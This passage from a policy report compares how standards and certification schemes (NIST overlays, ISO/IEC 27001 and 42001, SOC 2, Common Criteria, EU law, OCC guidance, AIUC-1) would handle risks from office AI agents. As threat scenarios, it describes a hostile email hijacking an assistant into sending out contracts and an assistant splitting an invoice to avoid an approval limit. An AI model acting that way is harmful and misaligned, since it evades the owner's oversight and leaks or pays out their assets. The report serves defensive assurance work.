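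NIST addressed a version of this problem well before agents. Its discussion of filters for AC-4 distinguishes structured data from unstructured data such as written language, which may not lend itself to rules about how sensitive the content is. *A Layered Risk and Controls Framework for Prompt Injection in Enterprise AI* criticises the common practice of relying on a classifier in front of the model to stop prompt injection. It divides an AI tool into ten layers that each need their own controls.

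New drafts still reflect the older way of thinking. In an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which uses past data to forecast or classify, NIST (2026) suggests parsing incoming data for system commands, much as software identifies SQL injection. This could work for readings from a machine's sensors, but one of the outline's two use cases is screening job applicants' CVs. If a language model does the screening, it could face the attack in David C's example, where a line hidden in a CV need not contain any command a parser would recognise.

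Two optional additions to SI-10 look relevant. The first restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, and NIST titles the second "injection prevention". The first would suit payments if the company were willing to accept invoices only as structured files from listed suppliers. Applied to the whole mailbox, it would prevent the assistant from answering anyone new. The second is unpromising despite its title, because a language model doesn't keep commands apart from data. NIST's list of candidates for the predictive overlay includes the first addition but not the second.

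AC-4 is a better starting point. One of its additions has software convert incoming data into a fixed internal format and then rebuild the data from that format. NIST considers this one of the most effective ways to stop attacks. The dual-LLM pattern would do the same for an invoice if the model without tools could return only the invoice number, the amount and the account.

The wording in the table applies the check to the model's tool calls instead of the text it reads, because tool calls have a formal grammar that software can check. This suits payments better than mail, where software can check the recipient's address but not whether the message is true. To be accurate, an overlay for mail would have to state that input validation cannot do what the control's name suggests, and rely instead on approval or limits on what the assistant may send.

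Without such an overlay, a supplier could meet SI-10 fairly easily by showing that the assistant's harness rejects attachments over a certain size and checks that a PDF really is a PDF. An assessor who followed the catalogue literally would have little reason to object, although neither check would stop a hostile invoice.

### How far NIST has got

NIST (2025) proposed its AI overlays on 14 August 2025, with five use cases: generative AI such as chat assistants, predictive AI, single agents, several agents working together, and developers. The single-agent case is close to the office assistant. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reported that it includes an "enterprise copilot" that might create calendar entries or streamline office work. NIST describes the overlays as a voluntary starting point.

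The work has gone more slowly than planned. NIST first aimed to publish a draft of the first overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead released an outline of the predictive AI overlay and a new plan for five documents. Drafts of the first two, an overview and the predictive overlay, were due by the end of June, and the agent overlay was scheduled last. NIST intended to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December 2026 the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, still offered only the January outline and listed no overlay for agents.

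The outline gives an idea of what the agent overlay may look like. NIST worked through 11 controls as examples, adding discussion to all of them, filling in a blank in one, and adding no new requirements. The blank was for when to scan for vulnerabilities, which should happen at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that depend on the risk. The new discussion of AC-6 names AI agents among the non-human users to which least privilege applies. For CM-4, which requires an organisation to analyse changes before making them, NIST warns that even minor changes could greatly alter a model's behaviour.

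This is good advice, but an assessor can fail a system only for missing a requirement, and discussion text adds no requirements. If the agent overlay follows the same pattern, companies will learn a lot from it, but certifiers will still have to decide what counts as a failure. NIST called its list of controls incomplete and asked whether to add new ones from outside the catalogue, so the final version may add requirements.

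The outline also assumes that the organisation already has NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems in place. That is realistic for a federal agency, but the company with 40 employees and an office assistant has probably implemented only some of them. An overlay that lists only the extra controls for AI would leave the rest unchecked. NIST invited suggestions for other ways to set the starting point.

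*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with draft guidance on securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that use AI. It follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide organised by the security outcomes an organisation should achieve. The profile is intended to help organisations set priorities, not to replace existing frameworks, and it refers them to the overlays for implementation. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, so it doesn't yet give certifiers anything firm to test against.

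In February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry in developing technical standards and open protocols for agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected it to cover security controls, identity and permissions, how agents from different suppliers work together, and testing methods. CAISI also asked the public how to secure agents, and NIST has a related but separate project on agent identity. None of this work is binding, though Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what large customers and financial supervisors expect.

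### What four other standards would find

A company buying an office assistant is more likely to see certificates and reports under other standards. Suppose the supplier runs the assistant as an online service and has been through the four best-known assessments.

ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to define the scope of its security management, assess its risks and choose controls to treat them. The organisation then compares these controls with the 93 listed in an annex and explains in a statement of applicability which it applies and why. The auditor checks whether this process works and whether the chosen controls operate. The standard does not name prompt injection, though a careful auditor may ask about it if the supplier has overlooked it. A buyer can learn more from the risk assessment than from the certificate, if the supplier will show it.

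ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, uses the same approach for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It adds an assessment of how an AI system could affect people and society, along with controls on data, the system's life cycle and outside suppliers. An auditor using it has more reason to ask what the assistant might do to a customer. But the standard doesn't specify which attacks the assistant must withstand or what rate of successful attacks would be too high.

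A SOC 2 examination assesses a supplier's controls against published criteria for security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. When the examination covers a period of months, the report lists the accountant's tests. Two other parts of the report are especially relevant to buyers of agents. One lists the controls that customers have to operate themselves, which may include setting the agent's payment limit. The other names outside providers whose controls the accountant did not test, which may well include the company that runs the model.

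Common Criteria evaluation is the only one of the four in which a laboratory routinely attacks the product. But it tests what the supplier has claimed, and a supplier could claim secure login and encrypted storage without mentioning hostile email.

The table shows how each assessment would probably deal with four faults.

| Fault | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 over several months | Common Criteria |
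|---|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee of the supplier can still open customers' mailboxes | Likely to find it, by sampling people who have left | Unlikely | Likely to find it, by sampling people who have left | No, because staff accounts are not part of the product |
| A hostile email makes the assistant send out contracts | Only if the supplier chose to test for it | May list the risk, but requires no attack | Only if a control in the report promises such a test | Yes, if the supplier claimed resistance and the laboratory is skilled enough |
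| The assistant splits a 900-euro invoice to avoid approval | Unlikely | May list the risk | Possible, if the report covers processing integrity and a sample includes the payments | Only if the claims include a limit on combined payments |
| The supplier switches to a new model without testing it | Likely, if its change rules cover models | Likely, through the life cycle controls | Likely, if its change rules cover models | The new version falls outside the certificate |

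The first row is a reason not to dismiss the older standards. An ex-employee who still has access to every customer's mail could do more damage than most hijackings, and red-teaming the model would not reveal that access. The middle rows cover what is new about agents, where the answer depends almost entirely on what the supplier chose to promise or test.

Meeting one standard doesn't prove that a supplier meets another. NIST publishes a table that relates SP 800-53 to ISO/IEC 27001 but warns readers not to assume that related entries are equivalent. The entries don't always match one to one, and people can disagree about which ones correspond.

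### A protection profile for agents

Under the Common Criteria, a supplier sets out the claims for its own product in a security target. A protection profile does the same for a whole type of product, such as firewalls, so that buyers can compare products that meet it. A group of buyers, a government or an industry body can write one. A profile for office agents might contain the following, again as an illustration:

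- **Product:** the harness, the approval screen, the memory store and the software that checks tool calls, with the model as an untrusted part
- **Threats:** outsiders who write emails and documents, a tool server that turns hostile, employees who ask for more than their own rights allow, and a model that overreaches without any attacker
- **Assumptions:** the bank enforces its own limits, the supplier list is correct, and the administrators are honest and competent
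- **Security functions:** identify who asked, label text from outside, check each tool call against the flow rules, hold irreversible actions for approval, and keep a log that the agent cannot alter
- **Evaluation:** a laboratory studies the design and attacks the product with a stated level of effort

Existing standards already have most of the vocabulary needed to certify agents. The Common Criteria catalogue security functions, including access control, information flow, imported data and audit records. They also rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. A hostile email that a beginner can write in an afternoon would rate as easy, while one that takes specialists a month and a cluster of computers would rate as hard. Laboratories have long used such ratings for other products, but they would need to agree on how to apply them to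 attacks written in ordinary language.

The existing process for handling changes to certified products is hard to apply to an agent's model. When a certified product changes, the developer analyses the effects, and the certifier extends the certificate if the change is minor or asks for a new evaluation if it is major. This works for a firewall whose developer has altered three files, but a new model replaces billions of parameters at once, and no one can tell from them which behaviour has changed.

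Evaluations also commonly take months, and a model may be replaced before its evaluation ends. The injection results for GPT-6 Astra came a month after those for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra was much harder to hijack. A supplier that wanted to keep its certificate would have had to leave customers on the older model.

Treating the model as untrusted, as in the profile above, avoids much of this. The certificate would then cover only what the surrounding software enforces regardless of the model's output, such as a rule that no payment above 500 euros goes out without approval. Changing the model would not affect that claim if the surrounding software stayed the same. The laboratory would also not have to inspect a model on another company's servers, which it usually can't do.

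The drawback is a narrower certificate, which could not guarantee that the assistant will do its job well or refrain from sending a customer a false but permitted message. If the profile also included a claim that the assistant rarely obeys hostile email, that claim would again depend on the model and need fresh tests with every new one. A sensible profile would separate the two kinds of claim, with a certificate for the surrounding software and a dated test result for its combination with each model.

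### Adapt the old standards or write a new one?

Pillitteri and Vassilev, of NIST, favour building on existing standards. They argue that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for other software, that many organisations already use SP 800-53, and that it is flexible enough for the special needs of AI. Assessors also have a published guide to checking SP 800-53 controls. A supplier could add the agent controls to an audit it already pays for, and the auditor would not have to learn a new framework.

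The eight controls partly support this view. Seven need additions that an experienced auditor would understand immediately, and even SI-10 becomes useful if it applies to tool calls. FDD's diagnosis also supports it. If most agent failures come from people granting too much authority, least privilege and change control, properly applied, would prevent more harm than a new document.

Supporters of a new standard can point to gaps in the catalogue. An assistant that splits a 900-euro invoice into two permitted payments may not break any of the eight controls. The controls limit what a program can do, but were not written for one that looks for ways around its owner's intentions. A control is usually either in place or not, whereas resistance to hijacking is a matter of degree and depends on who attacks and how often. In the comparison of frameworks for multi-agent systems, OWASP's scored highest,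 and it was the only one designed for agents.

Cost and timing somewhat favor a new standard. A short agent standard might suit a small company better than an overlay that presupposes many other controls. NIST has put agents last in its series, and private groups have already produced their own standards for AI agents, such as AIUC-1. But a new standard has to either repeat much of ordinary security or leave it out. A buyer who relied on an agent test alone would miss the ex-employee who still has access to the mailboxes. Several competing standards would also make certificates hard to compare, though European rules may determine which ones count for some suppliers.

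The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because an overlay can contain new controls. SP 800-53 already has workable controls for permissions, identity, logging, suppliers and changes, and rewriting them would mostly create differences for auditors to reconcile. But there is no agreed method for testing hijacking and overreach. That method has to be written from scratch, and it needs to specify the attackers' skill, the time they get, the number of attempts and how to count successes. Pillsbury expects CAISI's initiative to address testing, among other subjects.

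Such a method could stay outside the catalogue. An overlay could fill the blanks in CA-8 with a reference to the method's current edition, just as a building code can refer to a separate fire test. The method's maintainers could then add new attacks every few months while the controls around it stayed the same for years.

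## Where laws and regulators require proof

A company can ignore SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 27001 unless a law or contract requires it to follow them. European product law gives certain standards legal effect, although companies do not have to use them. American bank supervisors have taken a looser approach, suggesting what their examiners should look at without telling banks what to do.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

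European product laws set general goals, called essential requirements, such as protecting data from unauthorised access. European standards bodies set out the technical detail in standards they write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, products that meet the standard have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume they meet the essential requirements it covers unless they can show otherwise.

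A seller may prove compliance without following a standard, but then has to justify its own method. For an agent, that would include the choice of attackers, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Most sellers would rather follow a standard, and for some products doing so also spares them an outside assessment. But the presumption of compliance covers only what the standard covers. If the standard doesn't address hostile email, the seller may still have to show separately how the agent deals with it.

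### Agents under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to software and hardware that connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU, even free of charge. It doesn't cover an agent that a company builds only for its own staff, because the company doesn't supply that agent to anyone else.

Agents that run in the cloud are harder to classify. The Act treats remote data processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the processing or is responsible for it, and if the product would lose one of its functions without it. An office assistant that employees install on their computers is therefore a product, and the seller's own servers behind it are part of that product. If customers reach the assistant only through a website, it may be a service instead. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains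 that the Commission's guidance distinguishes software products from the mere remote provision of services. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects authorities and assessors to follow it. Sellers of two assistants with the same model, tools and permissions could therefore have different legal duties because only one of the assistants is installed on users' computers.

Often another company runs the model as a service. If the seller neither designed that service nor is responsible for it, the service probably isn't part of the product. The seller must still consider it, because the Act requires a risk assessment that covers the product's foreseeable use and operating environment. The office assistant is meant to read email from strangers, so a seller could hardly leave hostile email out of the assessment or address it only with a warning in the manual.

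The essential requirements are in an annex, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*. One part covers the product's properties and the other covers how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. The most awkward requirement for agents is that a product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it reaches the market. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness or susceptibility that a cyber threat can exploit, and calls it exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. Contestants hijacked all 13 models in the second Gray Swan competition, so the requirement, read literally, might bar from the market every agent that reads outsiders' text.

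Judging the product as a whole seems more sensible. If the payment server accepts only listed accounts, a thief gets no money even when an injection makes the model request a payment to them. This reading rewards designs that limit damage, but it does little to secure outgoing mail. A harmonised standard for agents would have to settle which reading applies.

Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Developers now replace models within months, so the seller of an assistant will probably change its model several times in that period. A change counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects the product's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The seller has to repeat the tests to find out whether a new model does either.

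### Self-assessment or an outside body

A product's category determines who must assess it, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*. Outside assessors are called notified bodies because a member state has designated them and notified the Commission.

| Category | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most software | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers | The manufacturer if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise normally a notified body |
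| Important, class II | Firewalls | Normally a notified body |
| Critical | Smart meter gateways | As for class II, unless the Commission requires a European cybersecurity certificate |

A product's core function determines its category. A browser with a built-in agent is still a browser, so it belongs in class I. An office assistant does not become an important product just because it contains a browser component. It is probably ordinary software, which its seller can assess alone before signing a declaration of conformity and attaching the CE mark.

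The assistant's permission to pay invoices does not change this result. A password manager may need an outside assessment while an agent that can spend its owner's money does not, a difference that is hard to justify by the harm each could do. The Commission can add categories to the list of important products. One criterion is whether a product has a function that could, through direct manipulation, disrupt, control or damage many other products or harm users' security. Agents with broad permissions might qualify, and their manufacturers would normally get at least 12 months to adapt.

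### The AI Act's cybersecurity duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. An email that hijacks an agent fits this description. The article also lists attacks specific to AI, such as corrupted training data and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, but it does not mention tools or delegated permissions.

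The duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These are safety components of regulated products, some regulated products themselves, and systems with a use listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of listed uses. Paying suppliers is not listed, so Article 15 does not apply to the office assistant, however much money it handles.

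That could change without any new software, because job applications also arrive in the company's shared mailbox, and an assistant meant for ranking applicants would be high-risk. If a customer adopts this use and the seller never intended it, the customer can take on the legal duties of the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, then requires the original seller to supply documents, warn of known failures and give access for testing. The seller is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Many sellers will probably add this restriction to their terms, so a company should check for it before letting an assistant rank applicants.

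Even then, the provider could assess the system itself, because among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems can require a notified body. The amendment does list "Agentic AI" under a code for emerging technologies, for which an assessor can seek designation. An assessor can combine this code with one for a regulated product or a biometric system. A medical device that contains an agent might therefore go to a body designated for agents, while an assistant that sorts CVs would not.

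A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, if its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands. The seller still needs separate evidence of accuracy and robustness, which Article 15 also covers.

These are the dates after the amendment.

| Date | What applies |
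|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: rules for designating notified bodies |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

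The amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems largely because standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that gets a new model and new tools every few months could quickly lose this exemption, unlike a machine that stays the same for ten years.

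### Two European standards for AI security

Europe already has a standard for AI security, but following it gives no presumption of conformity with EU law. ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The letters EN show only that it is a European standard. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports.

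The standard covers AI systems that people will deploy, including generative AI, and sets out 13 principles that span a system's life from design to disposal. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Several of its provisions apply to agents, though none mentions them. The wording of each provision matters to an assessor because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

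| Provision | Force | What it could mean for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Grant permissions on other systems only as the function requires, and assess the risk | Required | Justify access to the contracts folder and the payment tool |
| Where human oversight is a safeguard, build and verify technical measures for it | Required | Test what the finance manager sees before approving a payment |
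| Log system and user actions | Required | Trace a payment back to the clerk's request |
| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Recommended | Hire people who have hijacked agents before |
| Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | Recommended | Repeat the attacks when the model changes |
| Keep a log of changes to system prompts | Recommended | Show who removed the rule about asking first |

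A supplier could therefore meet every requirement without an outsider attacking its agent. Another provision requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, which partly makes up for the weak rule on updates. This covers a planned switch to a new model, but arguably not an unannounced change by the model's provider.

ETSI requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, without specifying an attacker, a number of attempts or a success rate. It has a companion document on assessing conformance, TS 104 216, but two suppliers could still both claim conformance after very different tests unless the assessor adds a test method. ETSI warns that a higher risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

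The AI Standards Hub describes the standard as consistent with the British government's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice. A supplier could use much the same evidence for British customers, though following the code would not get it a certificate for agents either.

A separate draft from the other two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is meant to support Article 15. This draft, prEN 18282, can give a presumption of conformity only after the Commission publishes a reference to it. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly so that companies would have such standards in time. The draft's value for agents will depend on whether it turns Article 15's general wording into tests that specify the attacker and the number of attempts.

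### What American bank examiners may look at

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its 2026 guidance on model risk, which covers how banks validate the models they rely on, left out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* announced a separate framework for examiners, mainly for these two kinds of AI.

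The OCC's supervisory framework for bank use of super intelligence creates no duties. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not use it to assess themselves. But a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has a reason to prepare answers, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) recommends the framework to banks for insight into what examiners may consider.

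The OCC offers an illustrative method for sorting AI systems and agents into risk tiers, in which controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. A system's tier may depend on those consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to it, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data is, and how far the permissions extend.

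This approach suits agents better than the EU's categories do, although the European duties are binding. Giving the office assistant permission to pay invoices would not change its classification under either European law, but would probably raise its tier at an American bank.

When reviewing cybersecurity, examiners may consider access management, the integrity of data and models, monitoring, incident response and recovery. They may also treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, the places where an attacker could get in. The OCC sets no pass mark for resisting attacks, and the appropriate amount, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how much the use matters to the bank.

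The framework suggests adapting third-party checks to a bank's reliance on outside or continuously updated models. It also covers outside agents that use the bank's own channels, such as a customer's assistant that logs in to make a transfer. The OCC had proposed wider guidance on third-party risk in September, according to its *2026 bulletins* (2026).

### Government buyers

EU governments that buy products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act must consider the Act's essential requirements, including how well the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. They may add security requirements for particular uses if necessary and proportionate. A ministry could therefore ask for an outside test of whether an office assistant can be hijacked, even though the Act lets the seller assess its own product.

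In the United States, an agent sold to federal agencies as a cloud service will usually have to go through FedRAMP, which cannot yet draw on a NIST overlay for agents. Individual agencies and contracts can add requirements, so a supplier has to check each tender for conditions on agents.

### A European seller and an American bank

If a European company sells the office assistant as a program that customers install, backed by the seller's own servers, the Cyber Resilience Act will apply to its sales to European customers from 11 December 2027. The seller assesses the risks, including hostile email, documents how the assistant meets the essential requirements, signs the declaration and attaches the CE mark. It doesn't need a notified body. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply as long as the assistant isn't intended for a listed use such as ranking job applicants.

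An American national bank then buys the same assistant to pay its own suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products supplied on the EU market, so it doesn't require the seller to do any of this for a copy used only in the United States. Even if that copy carries a CE mark, the mark is weak evidence for an American examiner, because it may be based entirely on the seller's own assessment. The risk assessment and test results behind the mark are more useful, and the bank should ask for them. It would still have to add evidence about its own installation, which it could organize under the OCC's six headings.

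| OCC heading | Evidence the bank could prepare |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A list of what the assistant may and may not do, who can instruct it, and which payments need approval |
| Risk | An assessment that puts it in a high tier because it makes payments that are hard to reverse |
| Control | Results showing that the payment server refuses unlisted accounts and unapproved payments over the limit |
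| Oversight | A named owner, and a record of how many planted false payments the approver caught |
| Resilience | A timed drill in which staff cut off the assistant in the middle of a task and pay the remaining invoices by hand |
| Assurance | Attack results for this installation, with attempts and successes for each outcome |

The bank can produce most of this itself, but it needs the seller to permit attacks on the assistant and to give notice before the model changes. The OCC's framework doesn't oblige the seller to do either, so the bank should get both into the contract before it connects the payment tool.

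## Certification schemes for agents now on offer

Each bank that wants to test a supplier's office assistant by attacking it has to get permission in its own contract. The supplier would rather go through one assessment and show the result to every customer. Two schemes offer something like this. AIUC-1, which certifies a particular agent, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents. STAR for AI, which assesses the organisation that provides the AI, comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

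### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched its standard in 2025 and presents it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the full text of the standard's 15 July 2026 release. That release has 51 requirements in six domains: 15 on accountability, 12 on safety, 10 on security, 8 on data and privacy, 4 on reliability and 2 on harm to society.

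Few suppliers will have to meet all 51 of AIUC's requirements, because AIUC describes at least five as optional and others don't apply to every agent. One optional requirement, C009, covers ways for users to pause or stop the agent. Anyone buying an agent that pays invoices has reason to ask whether the supplier included it.

AIUC lists the controls under each requirement as "shoulds" and "mays", and treats the mays as supplemental. It therefore uses these words differently from ETSI's standard, where "should" marks only a recommendation.

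Requirement B001 deals with hijacking. The supplier must have a programme of adversarial testing that covers prompt injection and follows a list of known threats. It should run tests at least once a quarter. Suitable tests include red-teaming and simulated malicious tool calls. The supplier should also keep the test records under restricted access and give each finding an owner and a deadline.

Read literally, B001 calls for a supplier to test regularly and deal with whatever the tests find. It doesn't set a minimum number of attacks, a skill level for the attackers or a maximum success rate, so two certified agents could differ in resistance as much as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the second Gray Swan competition.

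B006 requires safeguards against actions "beyond intended scope and authorized privileges". It doesn't mention attackers, so it covers agents that exceed their permissions on their own as well as agents that have been hijacked. The supplier should use technical means to restrict the agent to approved services and MCP servers, and an instruction in the system prompt probably wouldn't qualify. The supplier should also set up alerts for attempts to go beyond those limits.

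Domain D, on reliability, has two requirements about false statements by the model and two about tool calls. Under D003, the supplier should allow only approved functions, check each call's parameters before it runs, log the calls, and enforce rate limits and transaction caps. D004 requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's scope. It does not specify whether the testers should send requests directly to the tool's server, as a test of permissions should, or only through the model.

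Several safeguards that matter for the office assistant are only mays.

| Safeguard | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tests at least once a quarter | B001 | Should |
| Access only to approved services and MCP servers | B006 | Should |
| Caps on payments the assistant makes alone | D003 | Should |
| The finance manager's approval of large payments | D003 | May |
| Monitoring for changes to tool definitions after approval | B006 | May |
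| A separate, verifiable identity for the assistant | A003 | May |
| A log that reveals tampering | E015 | May |

A supplier could therefore hold an AIUC-1 certificate without monitoring for the kind of change that made the WhatsApp attack possible. A buyer should ask for a list of the optional controls that the audit covered.

### Changes during 2026

AIUC updates AIUC-1 every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, it merged two requirements into others. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists 49 requirements, but it is based on an edition earlier than July's. By July, AIUC had added two requirements, both relevant to coding agents.

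The first, A008, covers passwords, keys and other secrets. The supplier should detect them in what users type, keep them out of generated code, and securely store any that the agent needs for connected services. One suggested method is to fetch a credential only when a tool needs it, so it never stays in the prompt. The second, B010, covers generated code. For example, an agent that writes database queries should protect them against SQL injection by default. Agents should also avoid recommending software packages that don't exist, because an attacker could register the invented name.

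AIUC also changed the requirement on data access, which had limited access according to the user's role and the context. The July wording adds the agent's own role. The optional ("may") measures under the requirement now describe much of what an assessor would want from a chain of agents, including granting permissions for a single subtask and preventing an agent from silently inheriting its parent agent's broader rights.

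The July text mentions MCP in several places. It recommends that suppliers check access tokens on connections to MCP servers, a check that MCP itself leaves optional. Under the July text, validating the content that passes between an agent and its MCP tools is optional.

### From questionnaire to certificate

Fieldguide sells software to accounting firms, and its Field Agents help with audit and advisory work. On 6 May 2026, it announced a certificate for these agents (Fieldguide, 2026). According to CompliancePoint and AIUC, certification follows these steps.

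1. The supplier works with an accredited auditor on a scoping questionnaire, which determines the requirements that apply. Fieldguide's auditor was Schellman, a large American accounting and security audit firm.
2. The auditor gathers evidence about the controls and writes a report.
3. AIUC runs the technical tests, including attacks on the agent.
4. AIUC reviews the material and issues a certificate, which is valid for 12 months.
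5. AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, and the certificate lapses without them.

CompliancePoint estimates five to ten weeks for an organisation that already manages its AI risks in an orderly way.

The scoping step can determine how much assurance the certificate gives. An internal agent with limited access to data has to meet fewer requirements than one that talks to customers. The office assistant could be classed as internal because only employees give it instructions, but anyone who can email the company can put text in its prompt. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which lets the vendor choose what to certify. A vendor could certify a version of the assistant that only reads mail, then advertise the certificate next to the version that makes payments. AIUC has since proposed a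 definition to the Financial Stability Board that covers the whole system around an agent, including its tools and permissions, but the July requirements don't include it.

AIUC's testers attack an agent both as outsiders and with inside knowledge of how it works, according to *Security & GRC Decoded*, a podcast that had the company's co-founder Rajiv Dattani as a guest. Inside knowledge makes adaptive attacks possible, so a buyer should ask how much of the testing used it. If the supplier cites a large number of simulated attacks, the buyer should also ask how many of them differed in more than wording.

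The published text doesn't specify a test result at which AIUC would refuse a certificate. AIUC decides after reviewing the evidence, and outsiders can't check its decision because the test records are confidential. Some secrecy is justified, since a list of successful attacks would help attackers. But a supplier could publish the number of attempts and successes for each type of harm without revealing the wording of the attack messages.

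Most of what the public sees is the suppliers' own announcements. Fieldguide's announcement describes AIUC-1 as "the world's reference standard" and presents the certificate as validation that its agents "operate safely". AIUC was more careful when it told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a customer has configured an agent properly.

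Other certificates have followed. The accounting firm KPMG describes itself as the first of the Big Four with an AIUC-1 certified AI capability. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in November that BlackLine considers itself the first certified "agentic financial operations platform". Like Fieldguide, each company is first in a narrow category with few other members. BlackLine's product is probably the most similar of the three to the office assistant, and its buyers should find out which financial actions the testers tried to trigger.

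### Who accredits the auditors

Bodies that neither write the standard nor sell the certificates accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, whereas AIUC accredits its auditors itself. Schellman was the only auditor named when Zeltser wrote, and others have joined since. In its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards company BSI offers an "operational controls audit" of governance, policies, processes and controls. BSI's name on a certificate is therefore evidence about those controls, but much weaker evidence about how an agent handles hostile email, which AIUC tests itself.

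A supplier's auditor may also be only provisionally accredited. Sensiba, an American accounting firm, advertised AIUC-1 audits in *AIUC-1 Certification Services* while its accreditation was provisional. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. A buyer can ask whether the auditor was fully accredited on the day it signed the report.

The audit firms that AIUC accredits have reputations to protect and long experience of ISO and SOC audits, though not necessarily of judging an agent's security. AIUC may well know more about agent security than a national accreditation body does, but no higher body is responsible for noticing if it accredits a weak auditor.

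The supplier also chooses and pays the auditor. This is normal in certification. Zeltser writes that in SOC 2, audit firms compete for repeat business, and promises of a "fast and easy" audit have damaged trust in the reports. AIUC-1 may limit this problem, because all attack tests go through AIUC whichever auditor the supplier picks, so the supplier can't shop around for an easier test. But everyone then depends on one company's methods. If AIUC's testers overlook a kind of attack, every certified agent may be exposed to it. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

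The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, has now lent some of its authority to AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the institute and AIUC would jointly offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments. Combining them could be useful because SOC 2 would probably find a former employee who can still open customers' mailboxes, and AIUC-1 would test how an agent handles a hostile email. The combination makes the attack tests more independent only if someone other than AIUC runs or checks them.

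### Does the insurance make AIUC stricter?

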